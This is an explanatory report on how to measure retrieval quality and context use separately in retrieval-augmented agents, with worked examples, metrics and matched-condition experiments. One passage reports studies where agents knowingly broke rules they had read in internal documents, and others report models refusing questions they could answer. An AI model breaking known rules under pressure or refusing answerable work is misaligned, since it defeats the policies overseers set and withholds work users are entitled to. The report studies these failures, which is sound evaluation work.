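# Measuring retrieval quality and context use separately in retrieval-augmented language-model agents

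## What a retrieval-augmented agent does and why one score cannot locate its failures

A retrieval-augmented agent searches a collection of documents, worked examples, templates or past cases and gives some of what it finds to a language model, which then writes an answer or takes an action. This lets the model use information that was not in its training data, such as a company's internal procedures. The agent can fail because the search returns the wrong material or because the model uses the right material badly, and a success rate does not distinguish between the two.

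Retrieval-augmented generation grew out of question answering. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, name three foundational works, all from 2020: REALM, Dense Passage Retrieval, and the paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues that first formulated the method.

### One task from request to output

Take an invented agent that builds automated workflows for an IT department. An employee asks for a workflow that checks every night which security certificates will expire within thirty days, opens a ticket for each one and emails its owner. The *store* is the department's collection of several hundred finished workflows, which serve as templates. The agent turns the request into a *query*, perhaps "certificate expiry ticket email". (In many agents the model writes the query itself and can search again, so a bad search may be partly the model's doing.)

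The *retriever*, the component that selects items from the store for a query, returns a ranked list. Suppose the first item is a template for renewing certificates automatically, and the second is a template that checks servers every night for low disk space, opens a ticket and emails the server's owner. The renewal template shares the request's vocabulary but does the wrong job, so it is a *distractor*, an item that looks relevant but does not help. The disk template never mentions certificates, but it has the structure the task needs, and an expert preparing this task for an evaluation would mark it as *gold material*, the right item to find.

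The disk template can still get lost before the model reads it. A model can take in only so much text, so some step has to trim the list and pack it. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this loss on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two Wikipedia passages. Packing dropped the answer in 27% of the 7,739 cases where the retriever had put all the gold passages in its top five.

Many agents add a further step called *loading*, in which they decide whether to open a retrieved item and bring its full content into the context. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes one version, where a skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources. At startup the agent sees only each skill's name and description, and it reads the full file if it judges the skill relevant. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) formalises a variant for large libraries,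 in which a retriever picks a few candidates by name and description and the agent then loads those in full. In both versions, the agent may not open a good template if its description is poor.

Once the template is open, the model must replace the disk check with a certificate check, change the threshold from a percentage to a number of days, look up the certificate's owner instead of the server's, and leave the rest unchanged. The output file must satisfy a *schema*, the formal rules about required fields, types and permitted names. "Model" here means the language model that receives the material and produces the output; some papers call it the reader or the generator. In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, Su, Long and colleagues (2026) divide the same path into retrieval, incorporation and application, and point out that a skill can be in the agent's working context without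 bringing any improvement.

IBM runs an agent of this kind, which Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*. The agent searches past workflows, uses the closest ones as examples, writes a new workflow in JSON and passes it to a checker. The paper's main measure, structural success, records whether the file obeys the schema and displays correctly. A file can pass and still use the wrong building blocks, so a second language model, used as an *automatic grader*, separately judges whether the workflow does what the user asked.

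A redesign of the system raised structural success across six models and 29 real requests from a range of 31.5–82.8% to 74.1–97.8%. Wrenn and colleagues credit building each workflow in pieces, which probably explains much of the gain. But the redesign also gave the model fragments of good workflows and written documentation for individual blocks, so the totals don't show how much of the gain came from easier steps and how much from better material.

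### Facts to use and procedures to adapt

Retrieved material can contain facts or procedures, and the two fail differently. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) defines facts as information that holds regardless of what the agent is doing, such as a user's name, and procedures as established ways of doing things, such as how to troubleshoot a failed login. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) applies the distinction in two prompts, one for generating background on a question without steps towards solving it, and the other for generating reusable steps without concrete numbers.

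An agent can use a fact as it stands. If the task is to find the address of the ticketing system and the retrieved page contains it, copying is correct. A template is useful because its structure carries over to a new task, but the agent still has to work out which parts carry over. If it simply copies the disk template, it gets another workflow that checks disks. *SWE Context Bench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that draw on earlier cases, reports that agents may fail even with the correct past case in hand, and that an agent which follows the old steps blindly can reproduce wrong decisions.

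This affects how an evaluator judges both the material and the outputs. For a factual question, an evaluator can often check whether the answer appears in the passage. A template never contains the answer, so the evaluator needs a broader test. Material is *sufficient* if a competent reader could complete the task from it. *Faithfulness*, the degree to which the supplied material supports the statements in an output, is a sensible requirement for an answer drawn from documents, but a workflow that stayed perfectly faithful to the disk template would be useless.

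The form of the store also affects how work is divided between retrieval and the model. *Anything2Skill* (2026) argues that ordinary retrieval mostly supplies fragments of declarative text, so the agent has to rebuild the procedure from manuals and logs every time. It proposes compiling such records into skills beforehand. A store of manuals might therefore contain everything a competent reader needs and still leave the hardest part of the task to the model.

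### The success identity

Suppose an evaluator has labelled every task in a test set according to whether the agent's material was sufficient. The overall success rate then splits exactly:

success = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Here r is the share of tasks with sufficient material, a is the success rate on those tasks, and b is the success rate on the rest. These are simple counts that assume nothing about how the agent works, but the evaluator has to decide where to inspect the material. An item that the agent never loaded counts against a if the evaluator judges the ranked list, and against r if the evaluator judges what reached the model.

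*Retrieval quality* is how far the material contains what the task needs, and r reflects it. *Context utilisation* is what the model does with the material. It affects a, but some of the successes in a come from *parametric knowledge*, which is what the model can already do from its training with nothing supplied. A proper measure of utilisation must therefore compare the model's behaviour with and without the material.

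The term b covers lucky guesses, parametric knowledge, and tasks where the retriever returned useful material that the annotators had not marked. It is not the same as the model's score with no material, because bad material can lower the score. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) looked at Wikipedia questions that GPT-5 Mini answered correctly unaided but for which the retriever had missed part of the evidence. Given the incomplete passages, the model got only 9.6% of the questions right, mostly because it declined to answer. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) uses a simpler version of the identity that leaves out b and multiplies the chance of correct retrieval by the chance of a correct answer given correct retrieval.

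Here is a constructed case with two systems, A and B.

| System | r | a | b | Success now | If material were always sufficient (r = 1) | If the model always used sufficient material correctly (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The sum is 0.54 + 0.01 for A and 0.51 + 0.04 for B, so both systems complete 55% of their tasks. A finds the right template nine times in ten but often fails to adapt it correctly, while B adapts templates well but often starts from the wrong one.

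### Choosing repairs

If a stayed the same, a perfect retriever would raise A's success rate from 0.55 to 0.60 and B's from 0.55 to 0.85, so a team working on system A would gain little from improving search. Each percentage-point rise in r raises the success rate by a − b percentage points, which is 0.5 in A and 0.75 in B. Each percentage-point rise in a raises it by r percentage points.

The condition "if a stayed the same" matters because both a and b can change with the retriever. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) tested three models with three retrievers on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and counted retrieval as successful only when it returned all the relevant documents. Moving from keyword search to search by meaning raised r from 0.244 to 0.347. Success rose by 2.8 points for Qwen3.5 and 0.6 for Apertus, whereas the identity predicts rises of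 about 3.5 and 2.3 if a and b keep their keyword-search values. Apertus fell short because its b dropped from about 0.18 to 0.15. Probably many of the questions that the better retriever newly covered were ones Apertus already tended to get right. The same kind of selection can distort a, since the tasks on which a retriever succeeds may be easier.

### Comparing models

With search by meaning on Natural Questions, the three models in that study all scored 0.24. They used the same retriever, so any differences in a and b must cancel out. Multiplying out the estimates of von Däniken and colleagues gives an a of about 0.40 for Apertus, 0.47 for Gemma3 and 0.46 for Qwen3.5, with b at about 0.15, 0.12 and 0.12. Apertus was the weakest of the three when it had the evidence, but made up the difference when it did not.

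Apertus caught up by almost never declining to answer. When retrieval failed, it declined 3.9% of the time, compared with 51.3% for Qwen3.5. The identity counts both a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" as failures, so von Däniken and colleagues also score whether the model answered correctly when it received the evidence and abstained when the evidence was missing. On that measure, Apertus scores 0.164 and Qwen3.5 scores 0.496. For work in which a confident wrong answer would be harmful, this measure is a better basis for choosing between the two models than their tied score.

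Equal answer scores can also hide differences between retrievers. *AuditKIT* (2026) ran two retrievers with the same model. One found 75% of the gold passages and the other 58%, but the answers had an exact-match score of one third in both cases. The test had six questions, so it illustrates the problem but is too small to support conclusions about the retrievers.

### Predicting behaviour on a new corpus

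A success rate measured on one store is a weak predictor of success on another. If systems A and B both moved to a store where r fell to 0.5, and a and b stayed the same, A would score 0.35 and B about 0.48.

Cho and Lee found drops of that size when they tested retrieval on questions that combine four separate facts. A strong retriever found everything it needed in its top ten results for 66.4% of such questions on Wikipedia, 27.9% on patents, 8.5% on company financial filings and 5.0% on the US legal code. They attribute this to near-duplicate passages, which fill the top ten with the same facts. The other terms also varied between collections. When retrieval was complete, GPT-5 Mini correctly answered 82–83% of the finance and law questions that it could not answer unaided, but 71.3% of the patent questions.

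Their end-to-end results, averaged over nine retrievers and questions of all lengths, show the same pattern as A and B in real data. Accuracy was similar in the two domains, at 55.9% on finance and 58.4% on patents. But retrieval was complete for only 42.5% of the finance questions, compared with 60.6% of the patent questions, and the model alone could answer 42.3% of the finance questions and 25.0% of the patent questions. The finance score depends much more on what the model already knew, so it would be unreliable for filings published after the model's training ended. For a new corpus, an evaluator can measure r without running the model, but has to run it on a sample of tasks to estimate a and b.

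### When the retrieved item is a rule

Suppose the IT department's store also holds a policy requiring the communications team to sign off on any workflow that emails staff. An agent can ignore the disk template and still succeed by writing a correct workflow from scratch. If it ignores the sign-off policy, it has failed even if the workflow runs perfectly, but a test that only runs the workflow will record a success. Ignoring a retrieved rule or policy is a compliance failure, so the definition of success has to include following it.

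Better retrieval may do very little for such failures. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) pressed twelve open models to finish office tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 43.6% of runs when it was in an internal document, compared with 8.5% when the user stated it in the request. In 98.3% of the violations involving a document, the text of the rule was in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of 98 violations, an automatic grader found 87 in which the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

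An agent can also fail to comply because of a simple mistake. Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026), in *HANDBOOK.md*, tested agents working under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and the best of thirty configurations passed 36.2% of trials. In one task, the handbook required a manager's approval for items above $5,000. Claude Opus 4.8 found the approval message for a $7,500 item and looked up who had posted it. The poster was the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Although the model had retrieved every fact it needed, it reasoned its way to the false conclusion that he was the finance controller and cleared the item.

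Other agents never open the rule. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, logged which policies its agents read and found that they opened, on average, 29.3% of those the task required. The figure was 18.5% in trials that failed on policy compliance and 66.4% in trials where the agent produced fields that contradicted the record, so in the latter the agent had usually read much of the relevant policy. The final outputs may look equally non-compliant, and only the log can show whether the agent had read the rule it broke.

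## Scoring the retrieved material on its own

An evaluator can score a retriever's output before any model reads it. The usual measures come from search-engine research and need only a ranked list and a set of gold labels for each task.

### Ranking metrics on one short list

Suppose experts decide that the certificate workflow needs three items from the store: the disk template for its structure, a page describing the certificate inventory, and the policy on emailing staff. The retriever returns these five items:

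| Rank | Item | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certificate-renewal template | no |
| 2 | Disk-space template | yes |
| 3 | Memory-usage template, nearly identical in structure to the disk template | no |
| 4 | Certificate inventory page | yes |
| 5 | Password-reset template | no |

*Recall at k* is the share of all gold items that appear in the top k. The list contains two of the three gold items, so recall at 5 is 0.67. *Precision at k* is the share of the top k that is gold, here two out of five, or 0.40. *nDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on the order. Each gold item in the top k adds 1/log₂(rank + 1), and the evaluator divides the total by the total for a perfect ordering. The gold items at ranks 2 and 4 add 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. A perfect list would have the three gold items at ranks 1 to 3, for a total of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so nDCG at 5 is 0.50.

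All three numbers depend on complete labels. The experts did not mark the memory template, though it would have served as well as the disk template. If they had, precision would be 0.60 and nDCG 0.61 for the same list. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) found many such gaps when they tested which passages helped four models answer questions. They inspected the helpful passages that annotators had not marked and judged most of them genuinely useful. The annotators may have missed these passages because they were never shown them.

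Marking the memory template as gold would create a different problem, because precision would rise even though an agent that already has the disk template gains almost nothing from a second copy of the same structure. Standard metrics value each item separately, so near-duplicates like those Cho and Lee found in financial filings can inflate a score if annotators label them all as gold.

Mean recall also doesn't show whether the retriever found everything needed for any single task. A retriever that finds two of the three necessary items on every task has a mean recall of 0.67, and so does one that finds all three on two-thirds of the tasks and nothing on the rest. Only the second retrieves complete material for any task. When tasks need several items together, the evaluator should therefore also report full coverage, the share of tasks for which the retriever returned every gold item. *FinRCA-Bench*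 (2026), a benchmark of root-cause analysis in finance, separately reports correct outcomes in 72.44% of cases and strictly sufficient evidence in 5.72%. The percentages have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading, but they suggest that many correct diagnoses did not rest on complete evidence.

The metrics also treat all non-gold items alike. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage and four distractors, which were either weak or strong. Strong distractors were passages that usually led a model to attempt an answer. Any standard metric would score the two lists the same, but accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the strong distractors. The position discount in nDCG also fits models poorly, because it assumes a person who reads from the top and loses patience.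 As the relevant passage moved down the list, a Qwen model's accuracy fell in the middle and recovered towards the end, while nDCG only fell.

### Relevance, sufficiency and utility

Much of this trouble comes from using one gold label for several properties. An item is *relevant* if it is on topic. Material is *sufficient*, as before, if it contains enough to complete the task. It has *utility* for a particular model if it raises that model's success. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between relevance and utility to a 1971 paper by William Cooper. Search researchers mostly optimised relevance because annotators could label it, whereas usefulness depended on who was searching and why.

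The certificate-renewal template is relevant but does not help, and it may well do harm. A passage that gives the boiling point of water is sufficient for a question about it, but has no utility for a model that can answer correctly without the passage. Material can also be useful without being sufficient, when it supplies one missing fact and the model can produce the rest.

### The Sufficient Context study

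The best-known attempt to label sufficiency is *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether wrong answers come from inadequate material or from poor use of adequate material. It defines a question as having sufficient context if and only if a plausible answer exists given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace.

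This definition does not require anyone to know the correct answer, so a running system can apply it. However, context can be sufficient but wrong. An outdated page with a clear answer gets the same label as the current page, so the evaluator has to check accuracy separately.

Joren and colleagues count context as sufficient if the reader can answer the question by combining facts in it, but not if the reader has to invent connections between them. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Contradictory or inconclusive context is insufficient.

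To label material at scale, the researchers used a language model that saw only the question and the context. They tested it on 115 hand-labelled instances, made deliberately hard by adding closely related text that did not answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human label 93.0% of the time, compared with 87.0% without the example. Searching the context for the known answer matched the human label 80.9% of the time. With so few instances, the true rate behind the 93.0% could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

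They then applied the labeller to three question-answering datasets. On Musique, whose questions require combining up to four facts, it labelled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient, even though the passages come with the dataset and the questions are supposed to be answerable. Some of those labels may be errors, but the result is a reason not to assume that a benchmark's own passages are sufficient.

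Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B were all more accurate with sufficient context. When they still failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Better retrieval alone could not have fixed those errors, because the context was already sufficient. In some of the apparent failures, the source conflicted with the benchmark's reference answer. In others, the model combined the retrieved facts wrongly. Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause in many cases.

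The stronger models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, which is the range of b in the success identity. Much of this accuracy probably came from parametric knowledge, but the models still answered some questions correctly after the researchers removed those they could answer unaided. A guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, and a partial passage can supply the one link that a model lacks.

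Retrieval also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved material and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Both are 2024 models, so these rates are out of date.

### Later results on insufficient material

Results from more recent tests conflict on whether models answer without enough evidence or refuse too often. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. Model size did not reliably predict performance. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered fewer of the questions with insufficient evidence than the 32-billion-parameter version, but also refused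 more of those with sufficient evidence.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a pilot in which each question had three parts and the material often covered only one or two. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling it to answer only from the material, reduced this to 0%. The same instruction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 90% to 6%. With a stronger model as grader, Haiku's rates were 85% and 2%, so the instruction had a large effect under both graders.

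Telling a model to answer only from the retrieved context can stop it from using what it knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model this instruction with true but off-topic passages. The model declined all 147 times, although it could answer 83.7% of the questions without context. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, also found that when every document was irrelevant, models tended to refuse questions they could have answered.

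Differences in the insufficient material probably explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues used passages that named the right people and events but lacked a needed fact, which are much harder to dismiss than off-topic passages. Mohammadi cites Setiawan's similar finding that telling small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. Evaluators who report b should therefore also report the prompt and describe the insufficient material. The largest of the open models had 32 billion parameters, and Haiku is also a small model, so these rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

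Sufficiency should not vary with the model. Chen and colleagues treat it as a property of the question and the passages, and test labellers on pairs that differ in whether the evidence supports an answer. A labeller's score is the fraction of pairs in which it ranks the sufficient member higher, so guessing gives 0.5. A frontier model asked to judge sufficiency scored 0.784. Their own method, which combines three small components, scored 0.837 and took 36.5 milliseconds per question.

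Their work also shows how easily a test of a labeller can go wrong. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a near-perfect score of 0.993. The score dropped to 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. On another dataset, just counting the passages scored 0.891. An evaluator who makes insufficient cases by deleting passages may therefore end up with a labeller that has learned to recognise short contexts.

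### Scoring documents by the answers they produce

An evaluator can judge a document by how well the model answers with it, rather than by whether it looks adequate. Salemi and Zamani (2024) propose a method for this, called eRAG, in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For each document in the ranked list, eRAG runs the model on the question with that document alone, scores the output against the correct answer, and uses the score as the document's label. The evaluator then uses the labels to compute an ordinary metric such as precision or nDCG.

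Salemi and Zamani used Kendall's tau to measure how well different labels predicted the model's success with the full list. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For keyword search on Natural Questions, precision based on eRAG labels reached a tau of 0.529. Metrics based on the dataset's human labels never exceeded 0.216, and those based on relevance labels from the language model Mistral 7B never exceeded 0.060.

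However, the human labels applied to whole Wikipedia pages, and the study counted every passage on a gold page as gold, which put them at a disadvantage. The answering models were also very small by current standards, with 60 million and 220 million parameters. *Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested eRAG with three newer models. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known entities, eRAG's correlation with correct answers was between 0.02 and 0.06, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for plain nDCG. On Natural Questions, the two were about level.

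Testing documents one at a time also works poorly for tasks that need several documents together. If the certificate workflow needs a template, an inventory page and a policy, an agent given only one of them will fail, and eRAG will label all three useless.

The more basic objection is that a utility score depends on the model, so it measures context utilisation as well as retrieval. In the previous section, the retrievers in systems A and B supplied sufficient material on 90% and 60% of tasks. If an evaluator credits the retriever only when the model succeeds, A's retriever scores 0.54 and B's scores 0.51. The scores differ by only 0.03, despite the difference of 30 percentage points in retrieval, because A's retriever loses credit for its model's mistakes.

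There is good evidence that a passage's utility varies between models. Zhang, Bi and colleagues define utility as a model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy with no passage. On two of their datasets, only about half of the human-annotated gold passages had positive utility for a given model. Some passages did not help because the model could already answer without them, and others because it could not use the answer they contained. Each model did best with passages selected for it, next best with the human-annotated ones and worst with passages selected for another model.

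For Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, accuracy was 58.4% with the top twenty retrieved passages, 67.3% with the human gold passages and 78.6% with the passages found useful for that model. The last figure is a ceiling that no real retriever could be expected to reach, since the researchers selected those passages by trying each one and checking the answer. The order of the results matters more than that ceiling. Human labels remained useful across all the models, though they were not the best for any one of them, so they suit an evaluator who is comparing models.

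Newer utility measures predict success better, but the objection still applies to them. Trappolini and colleagues propose UDCG, a metric that gives relevant passages positive values and distractors negative ones. The size of each value is the probability that the model answers, instead of declining, when it sees only that passage. They report that UDCG's correlation with accuracy is up to 36% higher than that of traditional metrics.

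Saleminezhad and colleagues let the model reason over the whole list, then give credit to the documents it cites. For Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, the resulting score correlated at 0.83 with correct answers, compared with 0.59 for UDCG. But their method also reduces the credit when the model declines to answer. Because a declined question can never count as correct, part of that correlation reflects the model's decision to decline more than the quality of the documents. The score is therefore closer to a measure of context use than of retrieval quality.

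### Coverage for long outputs

A single yes-or-no label for sufficiency is too coarse for a report or a large workflow, which needs many pieces of information. Joren and colleagues' labels don't distinguish material that covers most of a question from material that covers none of it. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (Ju, Verberne and colleagues, 2025) presents a finer measure called CRUX, which scores the context without running the model under test.

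CRUX starts from a human-written summary of several news articles. A language model turns the summary into an open-ended request and a list of sub-questions. It also rates from 0 to 5 how well each passage answers each sub-question. *Coverage* is the share of sub-questions for which at least one retrieved passage scores 3 or more, so a second passage that answers the same sub-question adds nothing. A ranked version gives such repeats reduced credit. A *density* score compares coverage per word with that of an ideal selection.

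The evaluator can apply the same sub-questions to the finished report, which puts the losses in retrieval and writing on the same scale. On the 50 requests from one news collection, an ideal set of passages covered 100% of the sub-questions, but the reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote from it covered only 64.6%. The human summaries scored 95.3%, so grading can account for only a small part of that gap. Passages found by keyword search covered 44.4% of the sub-questions, and the reports written from them covered 35.8%. With no retrieved material, the reports covered 26.7%.

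Coverage also predicted the completeness of the reports better than the ranking metrics. Across 48 randomly assembled contexts of ten passages, its Kendall correlation with the reports' coverage was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for recall and 0.56 for nDCG. But when Ju and colleagues compared real retrieval systems using longer contexts of twenty passages, nDCG did better than coverage on one collection (0.70 against 0.60) and slightly better on the other. The human check used only three annotators and ten requests, and the method does not test whether the passages are true.

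The approach should work well for templates. For the certificate workflow, the sub-questions might be how a nightly check opens a ticket, where expiry dates are stored and who must approve emails to staff. The five items in the list answer two of these. The memory template adds nothing to the score because the disk template is also in the list. If the disk template were missing, the memory template would count in full, whether or not an annotator had marked it.

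### Predicting an agent's gains without running it

Measuring coverage requires sub-questions for every task. Computing a score from the text of the retrieved items alone takes much less work. Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, with agents that retrieve lessons from their own past attempts at mathematics, online shopping and software repair.

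Their score has two parts, both based on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Relevance is the average similarity between the task and the retrieved lessons. Diversity is the negative of the average similarity among the lessons. The total is relevance plus λ times diversity, where the evaluator chooses the weight λ.

Shen and colleagues compared this total with each task's gain, the agent's average result with the lessons minus its average without them. The correlation was weak (r = 0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation in gains. It was highest at a λ of about 0.6, so some diversity helped. They also found that a larger memory always made the retrieved lessons more similar to the task, but performance was best at an intermediate size. Such a score may be good enough for screening retrieval settings over many tasks, but it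 cannot show whether the agent got the lessons it needed for a particular task, since even the certificate-renewal template would probably score very high on relevance.

### Which property to score

The right property depends on the decision that the score has to support.

| Purpose | Property | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning or comparing retrievers on one store | Relevance | Recall at k, with k set to the number of items the model actually receives |
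| Locating failures or comparing models | Sufficiency | The share of tasks with everything they need, or coverage when a task has many parts |
| Choosing a retriever for a model that is already fixed | Utility | The gain over no material, measured again after any change of model or prompt |

Of these, only sufficiency can serve as r in the success identity. It should describe the material that reached the model and, if the agent searches repeatedly, everything the agent gathered during the session. Automatic labels make this practical, but they contain errors, so a sample is worth labeling by hand. A team that reports utility should name the model and the prompt next to the number, since changing either can change the score even if the retriever stays the same.

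## Running the same tasks with no material, retrieved material and correct material

A sufficiency score describes the material that reached the model, but not how much that material helped. To measure this, an evaluator runs every task several times, varying the material and keeping the model, instructions, scoring rule and decoding settings (which control the randomness of the model's word choices) the same. A systematic difference in success then comes from the material.

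### The matched conditions

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, runs each question under four conditions. For the certificate workflow they would look like this:

| Condition | What the model receives | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| No material | The request alone | Parametric knowledge and guessing |
| Retrieved | The five items that the retriever returned | The retriever and the model together |
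| Gold | The disk template, the inventory page and the email policy | What the model can do with the right items and no distractors |
| Full context | The whole store | Whether the model can find and use the right items in a long input |

Neither the no-material run nor the gold run uses the retriever, so the difference between their scores measures context utilisation alone. The full-context run does not use the retriever either, but the model must find the relevant items itself. This run is possible only if the whole store fits into the model's context, and several hundred workflows might not fit.

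Changing only the material is difficult because correct material is usually shorter than a retrieved list, so the two conditions differ in length as well as content. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) controls for length by building three sets of passages for each question: one with the complete evidence, one with part of the evidence padded with neutral text, and one with passages that match the search terms but contain no evidence. The word counts of the last two stay within 10% of the first. If a model does worse with the irrelevant passages than with nothing, the unhelpful text is the cause. Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation*, ran a similar check with questions on combustion science. Accuracy was 23.35% with no material and 21.1% with good passages that did not contain the answer.

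The instructions also need attention, because "answer from the context" makes no sense when there is no context. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested how much the wording matters. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 19.5% of 200 questions correctly with no material. With retrieved passages, it scored 12.0% when told to answer from them, 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped, and 9.0% with no instruction about them. The wording therefore explains little of the drop in accuracy.

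A scoring rule can favour one condition even if the evaluator applies it to all of them. Pandey required an exact match with the reference answer, so when the reference was "1889", a model that wrote "According to the context, the Eiffel Tower was constructed between 1887 and 1889" failed. If passages lead a model to write fuller answers, this rule will make the passages look harmful.

Unreadable outputs cause a similar problem. On one of Xia's long-input tests, Gemma3-12B broke the required output format in 16.3% of full-context runs and in none of the retrieved runs. Xia counted these outputs as wrong, which gave a full-context score of 0.521. Leaving them out would have raised the score to about 0.622.

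### The selection problem

An evaluator without gold runs might instead measure success on the tasks where the retriever succeeded, which is the term a in the success identity. This measure can mislead if those tasks are easier than the rest. Pandey's results for the 3-billion-parameter model show how much this can matter.

| | Passages contain the answer (about 70 questions) | Passages lack the answer (about 130 questions) |
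|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the passages | 27.1% | 3.8% |
| Accuracy with no material | 37.1% | 10.0% |

The retrieved passages lowered accuracy in both groups. In the top row, accuracy is seven times higher on questions where retrieval found the answer, but the bottom row shows that the model was already much better at those questions without the passages, probably because well-known facts are common in both the store and the training data.

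The size of the bias follows from a short formula. Let π be the chance that the retriever finds sufficient material for a task of a given difficulty, and η the chance that the model completes such a task with that material. If difficulty is the only thing that connects the two, the success rate on tasks where retrieval succeeded exceeds the average of η over all tasks by

Cov(η, π) / E[π]

Here Cov(η, π) is the covariance, which is positive when the retriever and the model tend to do well on the same tasks, and E[π] is the overall rate of successful retrieval. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for a different case, in which evaluators study a model's written reasoning only when its final answer is correct.

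Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The retriever succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. When the model has sufficient material, it completes 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. If it had sufficient material for every task, it would complete 60% of them. It completes 70% of the tasks where the retriever succeeded, because three-quarters of those are easy. The formula gives the same 10-point difference, 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10.

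Selection also complicates a result from Yang and colleagues. Their retriever found the source passage for 43.7% of the combustion questions, and accuracy on those was about 70%. With only the source passage, accuracy over all the questions was 87.3%. The researchers attribute the 17-point gap to distracting passages in the retrieved list, but the two figures cover different questions. If the retriever tends to succeed on easier questions, the distracting passages lower accuracy by more than 17 points. Measuring accuracy with only the source passage on the same 43.7% of questions would show how large the effect is.

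On the questions where the retriever missed the source passage, accuracy was still about 50%. Parametric knowledge cannot explain all of this. With no material, the models answered 23.35% of all the questions correctly. Even if all of those correct answers were to missed questions, they would cover only 41% of the missed questions. Some of the other retrieved passages must have helped, so the single source passage was an incomplete gold label.

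*The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) reports accuracy of about 9% on legal questions where retrieval failed, compared with 27% over all questions in the set with no retrieval. The wrong passages may have misled the model, or the missed questions may have been harder to begin with. In Pandey's data, the score with no material was only 10.0% on the questions that retrieval missed, so greater difficulty could account for a drop of this size.

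Gold runs avoid the problem because every task receives the right material. An evaluator who wants to separate tasks by whether retrieval succeeded should report every condition for each group, as in the table above.

### The recovered share

The no-material, retrieved and gold scores combine into one ratio:

recovered share = (S_retrieved − S_no) / (S_gold − S_no)

The numerator is the gain from the retriever's material, and the denominator is the gain from gold material. A share of 1 means the retrieved material helped as much as the gold material, 0 means it did not help, and a negative value means it hurt performance. For the combustion questions, the share is (58.24 − 23.35) / (87.3 − 23.35), or about 0.55. Xia calls this ratio *oracle-reference normalized context utilization* (ONCU), and also calculates it for full context by replacing S_retrieved with the full-context score.

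Xia gives counterexamples to show that no single score can replace the ratio. Two systems can both score 0.60 with context even though one would have scored 0.10 without it and the other 0.50. Two systems can also both gain 0.30 from context even though correct material would have added 0.40 for one and 0.80 for the other. The remaining scores in the table are illustrative.

| System | S_no | S_retrieved | S_gold | Recovered share |
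|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

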